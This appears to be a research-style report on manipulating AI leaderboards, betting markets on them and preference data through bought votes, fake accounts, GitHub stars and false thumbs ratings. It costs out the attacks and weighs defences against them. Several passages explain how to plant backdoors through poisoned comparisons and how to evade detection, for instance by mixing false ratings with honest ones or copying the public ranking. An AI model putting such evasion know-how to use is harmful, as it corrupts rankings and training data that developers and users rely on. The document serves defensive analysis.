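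The researchers conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money. But an attacker who wants to change a result doesn't need to make a profit. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led. Fifty-two would cost $2.60 at Westwood's price and $324 at the price of the agent that was never caught. Neither figure includes the cost of accounts, and the attacker would also have to be invited to the right poll.

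### Careless answers and directed answers

Raters who follow a payer's instructions distort results more than raters who click at random to finish sooner, because they add bias rather than noise. Suppose honest raters prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. If random clicks replace 100 of those judgements, A's lead shrinks to about 590 to 410. If votes for B replace them, it shrinks to 540 to 460. About 170 directed votes would put B ahead, whereas random clicking by every rater would only bring the result close to a tie.

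Raters who use a chatbot to save time can bias the data even if nobody has bought their ratings. If many raters let the same chatbot choose, their ratings will share its biases. Westwood found a similar bias when repeating an experiment on whether people are more willing to attack countries that aren't democracies. The program usually guessed the researchers' hypothesis, and its answers supported it by 22 percentage points more than people's answers had. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents who failed the AI tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did.

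The program was easy to direct. Without special instructions, it named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it never to answer negatively about China cut this to 11.7%. In another test, an instruction to favour the Republicans raised support for their next presidential candidate from 38.3% to 97.3%. The personas still reported their party affiliation much as before, so checking respondents' backgrounds would have revealed nothing odd.

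Careless work and traded accounts have been found on real platforms, while the evidence for directed answers comes from Westwood's demonstration. The account traders in AlgorithmWatch's investigation wanted wages, and the article doesn't describe anyone selling ratings that favour a particular model.

Directed ratings have no market price, but the size of a bribe gives a rough estimate. At two minutes per judgement, a rater earns 3.3 cents for each one at $1 an hour, or 83 cents at $25 an hour. If an attacker could bribe raters by doubling their pay, the roughly 2,100 false comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a backdoor in a chatbot would cost between $70 and $1,750. At that pace, one person could make them in 70 hours.

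Finding the right raters could cost more than bribing them. Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, so raters may not know whose model they are judging, and an attacker can't choose which project the platform assigns to a rater.

### Where votes and stars enter AI data

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for GPT-2, an early language model. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the company collected web pages from Reddit links that had at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. About eight million documents remained after cleaning.

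Forum votes have also served as preference data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the source of the Reddit comparisons that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, pairs two comments on the same post and treats the one with the higher score as better. It leaves out pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted first, because older comments have had longer to collect votes. Bought votes can therefore create a false label only by lifting a newer comment above an older one. If the newer comment has 10 points and the older one has 12, three bought votes are enough.

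GitHub stars may not be a good way to choose training code. In *SantaCoder* (2023), Ben Allal, Li and colleagues trained a coding model only on projects with at least five stars, and it performed significantly worse than models trained on less selective data.

At least one developer still used both star counts and Reddit scores to select training data in 2025. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training methods, left out code from projects with fewer than two stars when it built its OLMo 2 models. Most of the models' training text came from a collection called DataComp-LM, whose builders chose web pages using a small model. That model was trained to recognize good text, partly using high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

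It is less clear whether the largest developers use votes or stars now. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not establish whether the company uses them.

### Six million suspected fake stars

GitHub stars are for sale, much as likes are, and their buyers leave a public record. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, searched the record from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns.

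The first pattern is an account that stars one project, does almost nothing else and then goes quiet. The second is a group of at least 50 accounts that keep starring the same projects at about the same time. The search required at least ten such projects, each starred by 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find this pattern hard to avoid because they promise quick delivery and reuse their accounts.

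The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some went to popular projects that probably hadn't bought them, as fake accounts may also star well-known projects to look normal. The team counted a project as having run a campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than a tenth of its stars overall and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of its new stars. That left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

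The method caught 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. It is harder to say how many innocent projects it flagged, but GitHub no longer hosted 90% of the flagged projects, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers think these projects probably spread malware. In a sample of the flagged projects that remained, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware.

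The 3.81 million stars are only about 1.2% of all stars given in the period. The share of projects involved matters more to a developer that filters by stars. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a campaign.

Sellers charged between $0.10 and $2.00 per star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. Even the cheapest stars cost about a hundred times as much as a like on social media.

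Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, while a 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more the next month. After two months, projects with more fake stars gained fewer real ones. The study can't show that the fake stars caused this, since people who buy stars may also run worse projects.

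### The price of passing a threshold

Bought stars can get a project through a data filter even if they impress no one. Suppose a developer trains on code from every project with at least 100 stars, and a project has 60. The 40 more it needs would cost $4 at 10 cents each, or $10 if the minimum order is 100. At $2 a star with a minimum order of 50, the owner would pay $100.

An average is harder to move because every honest rating counts against the buyer:

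stars to buy = threshold − honest stars

five-star ratings to buy = honest ratings × (target average − current average) / (5 − target average)

To raise an average rating from 3.6 to 4.0, a buyer needs 40 five-star ratings if there are 100 honest ones, and 4,000 if there are 10,000. With a fixed threshold, honest stars reduce the number the buyer needs. If the threshold is 100 stars, a project with 90 honest ones needs only ten more, however many stars other projects have. A karma threshold on Reddit has a little more protection because users can downvote a bad link, while GitHub has no downvote for projects.

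When a link needs only a few upvotes to qualify, there is little need to buy them. Anyone with three accounts could give a link three upvotes, and the same accounts could vote for hundreds of links. A filter like DataComp-LM's is harder to influence because it is trained on many posts, so one post that gets into the training set with bought votes has little effect on how the filter scores text.

Like false ratings, bought stars need to last only until an AI developer copies the data, so it doesn't matter that their promotional effect is short. Quick deletion still limits the distortion. About 84% of the projects with bought-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a developer that copied GitHub once a year would miss most of them.

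If a filter selects whole projects by their stars, every file in a selected project gets through. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a single project could hold that many files, so one $10 order might get them all past the filter. However, their documents were ordinary text rather than code, and the files would still have to pass the developer's other checks, such as near-duplicate removal.

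## Who would gain, and has anyone been caught?

Model developers probably have the most to gain from bought votes, because a high rank can bring customers and investment worth far more than the votes cost. But they would also lose the most if caught, and they can raise their scores legally. Bettors and governments have less reason to hold back. No case of bought arena votes or thumbs ratings seems to have been widely reported, though most of the evidence would be in companies' private records.

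The costs below are this reference's own estimates for each kind of buyer.

| Buyer | Aim | Rough cost | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Move from second place to first | $7,500 | Publicity, customers and investment |
| Rival developer | Push the leader down to second | $6,000 | Part of the leader's publicity |
| Bettor | Change which model is first when a bet settles | $7,500 or more | Less than $100,000 in some monthly markets, more in others |
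| Company | Make a chatbot accept one favourable claim | $13 to $1,260 to submit the ratings | Extra sales |
| State | Shift a chatbot's answers on a broad subject | $7,000 to submit the ratings | Political influence |

### What a place on the leaderboard is worth

There is no good public estimate of what a higher rank is worth. Fleisig and colleagues write that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity companies get, where investors put their money and ultimately how much developers earn, but they don't measure these effects. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

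Arena's finances are a better-documented sign of how much its rankings matter. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Over the same period, its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million to more than $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this revenue comes from its paid evaluation service.

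At that rate, Arena's customers pay it more than $11,000 an hour, while buying enough votes for first place might cost $7,500. This suggests that the price of the votes would not deter a large developer. It doesn't show what first place is worth to these customers, because they are paying for evaluations, not for a rank.

Pushing a rival down may take slightly less engagement than climbing past it. In the simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, moving the top model down to second took 557 votes and 35,000 interactions, about a fifth fewer than lifting the second model to first. But only the second-place model gains the top spot, so a developer in fifth place who paid for this would mostly be publicizing a competitor's model.

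### Betting on the leaderboard

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Two of them, Polymarket and Kalshi, run monthly markets on which model will lead Arena's text leaderboard. The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026.

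A bettor could win much less than these totals suggest, because the same contract can change hands many times and some trades may be fake. Fortune (2024) reported that the blockchain firm Chaos Labs judged about a third of the volume on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market to be wash trading, in which traders buy and sell repeatedly to make a market look busy.

The settlement rules would help an attacker. For the December 2026 markets, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December and Polymarket checks it at noon, so a false lead would need to last only a short time. Under Kalshi's contract terms, revisions made after a contract expires do not count, so the result would stand even if Arena threw out the false votes the next day. A different Kalshi contract pays if a company has the top model on any day before a set date, so an attacker could choose when to act.

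A lead of one point on Arena could also be enough to win a bet, because both exchanges break ties in rank by score. Arena's scores have margins of error, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings, treats models within those margins as tied.

The easiest result to change is not always the most profitable. These markets use a version of the leaderboard without style control, meaning it doesn't adjust for features such as an answer's length and formatting. On 24 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on that version, 11 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon had 20,000 votes, it would need about 650 extra wins over equally strong opponents to catch up, roughly what the simulated attack needed to reach first place.

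However, both models belong to Google, and Polymarket's contracts name companies, so swapping the two would change the result only on Kalshi, whose contracts name models. Kalshi's October volume counts each contract at its $1 payout, so all the winners together could have received at most about $97,000. Markets for a single day can be even smaller. Struct shows $48,000 of trading by 332 people on whether one Claude model would be first on 1 May 2026.

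Polymarket offers larger prizes, but winning one could take a bigger attack. On 24 November its prices implied a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would have November's top model. At that price, 100,000 contracts would cost $1,450 and pay $100,000 if Anthropic won. But an Anthropic model would have to pass three Google models. In the simulation, climbing from fifth place to first took 206,000 interactions, which would cost about $33,000 at the middle estimate's prices. The bet would lose money on average unless the attack worked more than about a third of the time. Buying that many contracts would probably also push up their price.

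Under US law, regulated prediction markets may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*. They must also be able to detect and investigate violations of their own rules, as Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) explains. If a few thousand dollars of votes can change which model ranks first, it is hard to see how a contract on that ranking meets the first requirement. Selig (2026), chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, told Congress that the agency would pursue anyone who engaged in fraud, manipulation or insider trading.

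Inside information could be a cheaper way to win these bets than false votes. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that the bets fuelled suspicions that some traders have private information. Someone who knew a strong model was about to join the leaderboard could bet on it without casting any votes.

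### Companies and states that want different answers

A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product might cover the cost of false ratings with few extra sales. If it makes $8 on each sale, like the Amazon seller in the earlier example, it would recover $1,260 after 158 sales. But the company can't tell whether the developer used the thumbs ratings it bought, whereas an Amazon seller can see a fake review and watch sales. Any change in the chatbot's answers might appear months later, and it might have another cause.

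The company could instead advertise, or publish web pages that chatbots find when they search. The pages cost little to write, and the company can check within days whether chatbots repeat them.

A state has a similar choice between publishing a story widely and manipulating thumbs ratings. A story posted on many websites and social media accounts reaches people directly and may also end up in training data. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp codes rise before elections, which suggests that some political buyers already pay for fake accounts. A state that already had accounts and staff could add thumbs ratings at little extra expense, and might do so if it wanted to change an answer without leaving a public trail. There is no good evidence that any state has tried this.

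### Legal ways to raise a score

A developer can raise its score without false votes by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this favoured a few large companies that could do it on the arena. The researchers found 43 private versions from Meta, 27 on the main arena and 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

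Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the highest one probably had the most. According to Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to argue that the gain could exceed 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the amount of luck in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes arrived.

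Arena seems to be right about the size of the advantage, since the ordinary margin of error on 3,000 votes gives a similar figure, about 14 points. But 11 points matters at the top of the leaderboard, where seven points separated first from second in November 2026. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it planned to label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the site pooled the old and new votes, an 11-point advantage would still be about 6.6 points when Arena removed the label.

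The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a developer whose research lab contributed to the study, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. But even when the rules are the same for everyone, a company that can afford to build dozens of versions has an advantage.

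Meta's Llama 4 shows that a company can raise its ranking a long way by legal means. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena score of 1,417, enough for second place. As Meta disclosed in the announcement, the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. LMArena argues that any large gain from private testing must come from real improvements to a model, but Meta did not release the version that earned the high score.

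Entering more models can also help a developer, even if it doesn't intend this. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without each family of related models and found that a family's presence could move other models by up to four places. One version of Google's Gemma ranked two places higher because other Gemma models were on the leaderboard. Chance explained some of these shifts but not all. A developer that gained this way could truthfully say it had only entered its own models.

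### What exposure would cost

For a developer, the price of the votes matters much less than the risk of getting caught. Buying votes makes financial sense only if:

value of the higher rank > attack cost + chance of exposure × loss from exposure

In an invented example, a developer might gain $10 million from first place and lose customers and investment worth $500 million if exposed. The attack would then be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below about 2%. Raising the attack's cost from $7,500 to $326,000 would hardly change that threshold.

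The loss could be smaller than it seems. The Llama 4 episode embarrassed Meta, but Arena did not exclude the company, and in November 2026 IT之家 listed Meta's Muse Wonder in fourth place. Buying votes would be a more serious offence than publicising the score of an unreleased version, so the episode is weak evidence of how customers would react. A developer might also be able to blame an overenthusiastic employee or fan. Arena would have to be careful about punishing the model that benefited, because a rival could have bought obvious fake votes to get that model punished.

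Reputation does little to deter a bettor, who may be unknown to the public and has no model to sell. The main risks are losing the stake, having the exchange withhold the winnings and being prosecuted. The cost of the votes matters much more to a bettor than to a developer, because the possible winnings are smaller. At the high estimate of $326,000, an attack on most of these markets would be unprofitable.

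Exposure also deters states less, because they can deny involvement or work through contractors, and prosecutors may not be able to reach the people responsible. Like a model developer, a company that buys favourable ratings has a brand to protect, but investigators would first have to link the accounts to the company.

### What the lack of known cases shows

In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". The researchers had told the site about the weakness the previous August, so it had months to look for attacks, but its checks might have missed an attacker who behaved like an ordinary visitor. The statement is almost two years old, and it is unclear whether Arena would still say the same. Since then, the site has become more valuable, and the betting markets have grown and then shrunk.

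Suppose Arena detected half of all attacks and made a fifth of those public. Each attack would have a one in ten chance of becoming known, and there would be a 35% chance that ten attacks all stayed secret. Someone who initially thought one attack and no attacks were equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 47% after hearing of no cases. If Arena detected 90% of attacks and published every one it detected, they should lower it to 9%.

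Nobody outside Arena knows which of these is closer to the truth. The published simulations used old votes, so they don't measure how many attacks the live site would catch. Arena's business depends on people trusting the rankings, so it has reason to find attacks but also reason not to publicise them.

At least one operator of another kind of ranking system has looked for manipulation and published the results. *Riot Penalizes 296,416 Accounts for Rank Manipulation* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Riot Games, which makes the online games VALORANT and League of Legends, has banned or suspended that many accounts for rank manipulation since late 2025. Players have different motives from AI developers, and Riot's games have far more competitors than a leaderboard has models, so the number is weak evidence of how common arena fraud is. But it shows that rank manipulation can be widespread even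 when most cases never make the news.

The lack of reported manipulation of thumbs ratings is even weaker evidence that it hasn't happened. Only the developer can see a chatbot's ratings, whereas Arena has released large sets of votes that outsiders can examine. If fake accounts had slightly changed a chatbot's answers, users might never notice.

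## Which defences raise the price most?

The most dependable way to make bought arena votes expensive is to raise the price of each account and limit what it can do, because the two effects multiply. The middle estimate for moving a model from second place to first was about $7,500. If every account needed a $3 phone plan, the attack would cost about $32,000. If each account could also submit only three prompts instead of ten, it would cost about $95,000. A CAPTCHA on every prompt would add at most $360.

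The table shows the effect of changing one part of the middle estimate at a time. In that estimate, the attacker submits 90,000 prompts from 9,000 accounts, pays people 5 cents per prompt and loses half the votes to the site's checks.

| Change | Total cost | Honest users who lose out | Does it stop a buyer who hires real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,500 | – | – |
| Each account needs a $3 phone plan | $32,000 | People without their own mobile number | No |
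| Each account needs an ID check and costs $25 | $230,000 | People without papers, or unwilling to show them | No |
| One prompt per account | $31,000 | Anyone who wants to ask a second question | Partly, as the buyer needs 90,000 people |
| CAPTCHA on every prompt | $7,900 | Everyone, especially people with poor sight | No |
| Only new prompts count | $205,000, or no change | People who ask common questions | Only if they need new software for each prompt |
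| The site discards 90% of bought votes | $36,000 | People with unusual tastes | Not if they mostly vote honestly |

One trader asked $25 for an ID-checked account on Outlier, a platform for paid raters. An ID-checked Arena account has no known price.

### Making accounts more expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider a compulsory login the most effective way to raise the price of an account. An attacker needs thousands of email or social media accounts, while an honest visitor needs only one and usually has it already. But people may behave differently without anonymity. If they stop asking about their health or their boss, the ranking will reflect a narrower set of questions.

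How much a login requirement adds to an attacker's costs depends on which credentials the site accepts, from a 7-cent Google account to a $3 phone plan. A site can make attackers pay closer to the higher price by rejecting virtual numbers and limiting how many accounts can share a number, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. These rules also shut out some honest people who use internet-based numbers or share a phone.

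Payment checks can raise the price much further. Fake reviews, for example, cost several times as much where reviewers have to buy the product. But the site has to verify the payment itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a blockchain-based system for rating AI agents, in which reviewers can declare that they paid for a service. On one blockchain, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings with such a declaration (713 of 770) as coming from fake identities, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence of any interaction.

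A minimum account age mostly delays attackers, and it makes honest newcomers wait just as long. X's Community Notes requires accounts to be six months old, and keeping a $3-a-month phone plan for that long would cost $18 per account. An attacker who wants to promote a model next month would need accounts that are already old enough.

The strictest check is proof of personhood, which tries to establish that each account belongs to a different living person, for example with a government ID or a face or iris scan. It would stop one person from registering 9,000 accounts. But it would also exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to hide their identity. A chatbot-comparison site would also have to protect very sensitive data. The trade in Outlier accounts suggests that some verified people would still sell their access.

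### Buyers who hire real people

A real person can pass every identity check, so the price of an account cannot rise far above what people charge to use their own. Some Amazon sellers paid reviewers a cash bonus averaging $6.24. If 9,000 people each wanted that much to submit ten prompts, the arena attack would cost about $61,000, far less than buying ID-checked accounts at $25 each. If the site also discarded none of their votes, 4,500 people would be enough, and the cost would fall to about $31,000.

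Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who hired many people to cast legitimate-looking votes, but identity checks make such an attack harder to keep secret. If each of 4,500 people had a one in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist or the site, the chance that at least one did would be 99%. Secrecy is easier for someone who wants to plant a single false claim in a chatbot, because ten people could supply 200 thumbs ratings by giving 20 each.

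### Limiting each account

Rate limits are effective only if accounts are expensive. Even with a limit of one prompt per account, the accounts needed for 90,000 prompts would cost only $6,300 at 7 cents each. At $3 each, they would cost $270,000.

A limit at the median number of actions, an example from Huang, Nasr and colleagues, would cut off up to half of honest users, including the enthusiasts who vote the most. A gentler option is to let people vote as often as they like but count only some of their votes. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, runs a small arena that caps each visitor's votes when it calculates the ranking. The arena also uses proof-of-human checks, a minimum reading time and rate limits. An attacker on such a site could unknowingly waste money on votes above the cap.

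### Making each prompt more expensive

CAPTCHAs add little to the price of bought engagement because they are cheap to solve. They can still stop the simplest software, but ordinary users have to solve them too.

Requiring new prompts, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose, seems to raise the price far more. If the site ignores votes on previously used prompts, an attacker whose software has to learn each prompt separately must spend another $2.20 on training data for each new one. For 45,000 prompts, that comes to $99,000. In the middle estimate, the attacker has to submit twice as many prompts, so the data would cost $198,000.

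The rule fails if the attacker can recognise the model without new training data, as the model's developer often could. The researchers' example is a model with a watermark, a hidden pattern in its text that the attacker knows how to detect.

A more serious weakness is that newer software, such as Cho and Kim's trained language model, doesn't need the same prompt twice. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models by measuring how likely each model was to write a given answer, often using only the first 30 tokens. Neither method requires $2.20 of new data per prompt, so the $99,000 figure is probably out of date.

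The rule would also make the site ignore some honest users' votes, because many people type the same greeting or ask for the same kind of poem.

### Spotting bought votes

A site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from other people's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which works as follows:

1. Use past votes to estimate how often honest people choose each model.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all of one user's votes to find how likely an honest person would be to cast them.
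3. Convert the result into a score, −2 × ln(probability), which is higher for more surprising votes.
4. Simulate many honest users and count how many score at least as high.
5. Flag the account if fewer than 1% do.

Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of honest votes in every contest. A typical honest user who votes ten times chooses the weaker model three times and scores 12.2. Someone who chooses the weaker model eight times scores 20.7, and the site flags the account because only about 0.16% of honest users would score at least that high. Someone who chooses it seven times narrowly avoids being flagged, because about 1.06% of honest users would score at least as high.

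The test needs enough votes from each account. In this example, even a user who chose the weaker model three times out of three could not be flagged at the 1% threshold, because 2.7% of honest users would do that by chance. A limit of three votes per account would therefore make the test useless, although it would also force the attacker to buy more accounts. A 1% threshold would also flag some honest users, and in the Arena data this could be almost 4,800 of the 477,322 users.

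In experiments, the test caught attackers who always voted for the target and chose at random in other contests. It failed when they used the public ranking to vote for the higher-ranked model in other contests. The target appears so rarely that almost all of these attackers' votes look normal. In the example above, someone who always chose the stronger model would score only 7.1, and the test flags only high scores.

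The site can set a trap for these attackers by adding random errors to the scores it publishes while keeping the true ones private. Votes that follow the published errors then give the attacker away. The site calculates:

likelihood ratio = probability of the votes if the user copies the published ranking / probability if the user is honest

Suppose A beats B in 60% of honest votes, but the site publishes scores that imply the reverse. Each vote for B multiplies the likelihood ratio of copying the published scores to voting honestly by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. After 12 votes for B in a row, the ratio is about 130, which is strong evidence of copying. An honest user who voted 12 times would probably choose A about seven times, leaving the ratio below 1.

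The published error in this example is very large, because it turns A's true lead of 70 points into a deficit of 70. If the site instead reversed a lead of seven points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026, the ratio would reach 100 only after about 115 copied votes between those two models. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also found that larger errors caught more attackers but moved models further from their true ranks. This defence would give readers a wrong ranking, and developers could reasonably object to losing first place because of a random number.

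The trap also catches only people who copy the ranking. A hired voter would pass both tests by reading both answers and honestly picking the better one whenever the target is absent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that it is not always possible to tell from people's reports whether they reached their views independently. For example, two honest people can give identical answers, and one person can reword a single opinion many times.

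A site that can't investigate every account could start with the accounts whose votes most affect the ranking. The method Huang, Shen and colleagues used to find two votes that decided first place would give the site a short list of such votes. Those votes may well be honest, so they justify checking an account but not banning it.

### Changing how votes become a ranking

Fleisig and colleagues propose different defences against each of the three kinds of manipulation they tested. Against strategic voting, they suggest verified logins, limits on viewing contests without voting, and checks for people whose votes always help the same model. They acknowledge that attackers could still spread false votes across a group or mix them with honest ones.

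To counter strategic prompting, the paper suggests grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then affect only the Hungarian part of the score. But an attacker could target the smallest groups instead. The paper's data had about 40 languages, and its analysis used those with at least 20 contests. If each language counted equally, 20 votes in the smallest would matter as much as tens of thousands in English. Weights that grow with a group's size up to a limit might be safer. The paper also outlines an untested formula that gives less weight to each additional vote on similar prompts and answers.

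The simplest defence against strategic nomination is to stop developers from entering many similar models at once, which would burden those with an honest reason to compare several versions. The team also tested a change to the ranking formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models:

weight = (1 − β) + β / rank

If β is 0, all wins count equally. If β is 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. The table shows how much a model could gain when an attacker added ten copies of the most helpful rival.

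| β | Largest gain | Average of each model's best gain | Pairs of models that change order without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | None |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | About 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | About 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | About 7.4% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75 because it prevents the most extreme gains, but 0.5 reduces both the largest and the average gain and changes the honest ranking less. Nauru uses a similar rule in its elections, where strategic voting and nomination seem far less effective than in Kiribati. The team tested the formula only against added models, so it may not help against false votes.

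*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using Condorcet rules, which choose any candidate that beats each of the others head to head. In the earlier example with five voters, three prefer A to both B and C, so A would win whether or not C stood. But arenas have few votes between some pairs of models, and sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a site would need another rule for those cases.

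### Filtering thumbs ratings

Chatbot developers can also drop raters who disagree with everyone else too often. Meta tried this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a model on some of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used it to predict the rest. If too many of a person's ratings differed from the predictions, the researchers removed all of that person's ratings.

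For this chatbot, filtering only slightly raised the reward model's accuracy at telling good responses from bad ones, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on ratings from careful paid workers helped more, giving 88.8%, even though there were only about 23,000 of these ratings and 94,000 from users. Adding the users' ratings to the paid ones raised this accuracy to 89.2%, but lowered accuracy at recognising unsafe messages from 90.4% to 87.6%.

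An attacker could get past such a filter by mixing in honest ratings. Suppose honest people disagree with the predictions 20% of the time, false ratings always disagree, and the developer drops anyone who disagrees more than half the time. An account could then give three false ratings for every five honest ones without being dropped. At 6.3 cents per rating, 200 false ratings would cost about $34 instead of $13. The filter could also drop honest people whose views are unusual, such as speakers of a dialect that the chatbot handles badly.

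Limiting how many ratings count from each account would raise the price more. If only one rating per account counted, the narrow claim and the broad shift would each cost about five times as much. If each account also cost $1, the broad shift would cost about $117,000 instead of $7,000. Most people rate so rarely that they would not notice the limit, but the developer would lose data if a few enthusiasts gave most of the honest ratings.

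Searching the text for suspicious examples seems much less reliable. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters, including a language model as a judge, on 100 poisoned training examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most versions caught none. The best missed most of the poisoned examples and scored 0.378 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The tests used training examples rather than ratings, but a false thumbs-up on an ordinary-looking answer could be at least as hard to spot.

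### Training methods that resist false ratings

Another approach limits how much damage any single rating can do, without trying to identify false ones. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate before training how far reversing each comparison could move a simplified model. They then remove the comparisons with the largest possible effect or give them less weight.

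They tested this on 160,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes, 30% of which the attacker had reversed. The table shows how far each model ended up from one trained on clean data, so lower numbers are better.

| Attack | No removal | High-impact comparisons removed | High-impact comparisons given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the comparisons with the largest effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
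| Steers the model towards a chosen behaviour | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The defence worked well against an attacker who chose exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the more realistic attack in the second row, it reduced the damage by only 5% to 9%, and all three of those models were also trained with a penalty for moving far from their starting point. The developer has to guess the maximum number of false comparisons and remove that many, whether or not they are false. When the attacker reversed less than about 20% of the data, the defence could do more harm than the attack, so it would be a poor choice against 200 false ratings in a million.

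Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether training can remove the incentive to lie. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two people, while answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But if the first person falsely reports that one feature of A is bad enough to cancel out its value, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins.

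The researchers prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k raters produces a result k times worse than the best one. As a compromise, they estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median of the estimates. If five people score a feature 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the last person changes their score to 100, the average rises from 0.52 to more than 20, but the median stays at 0.5.

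The guarantee covers only one person lying alone. A buyer who added six accounts that all reported 100 would control the median. The method also needs many ratings from each person, which few chatbot users give. The researchers have proved results about it but have not tested it on a language model.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies other strategyproof methods, including one that picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. A buyer who owned a tenth of the accounts would have a one in ten chance of being picked. Strategyproof methods can stop people from gaining by lying, but a separate defence is needed to stop one person from posing as many.

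Developers can avoid the problem for some tasks by not using ratings. As Sanderson and colleagues point out, a model can learn from answers that a program checks against fixed rules, which leaves no preference ratings to poison. This works for mathematics and code with tests, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether people like a chatbot's tone.

### Audits and independent tests

A developer could hold new ratings back for a few weeks and have trusted people rate a sample of the same responses. Checking 1,000 ratings at two minutes each would cost about $560 at California's minimum wage. If 10% of ratings were bought, the sample would contain about 100 of them, enough to reveal a broad attack if the trusted raters disagreed with them. But if someone had added 200 false ratings to a million honest ones, the sample would probably contain none.

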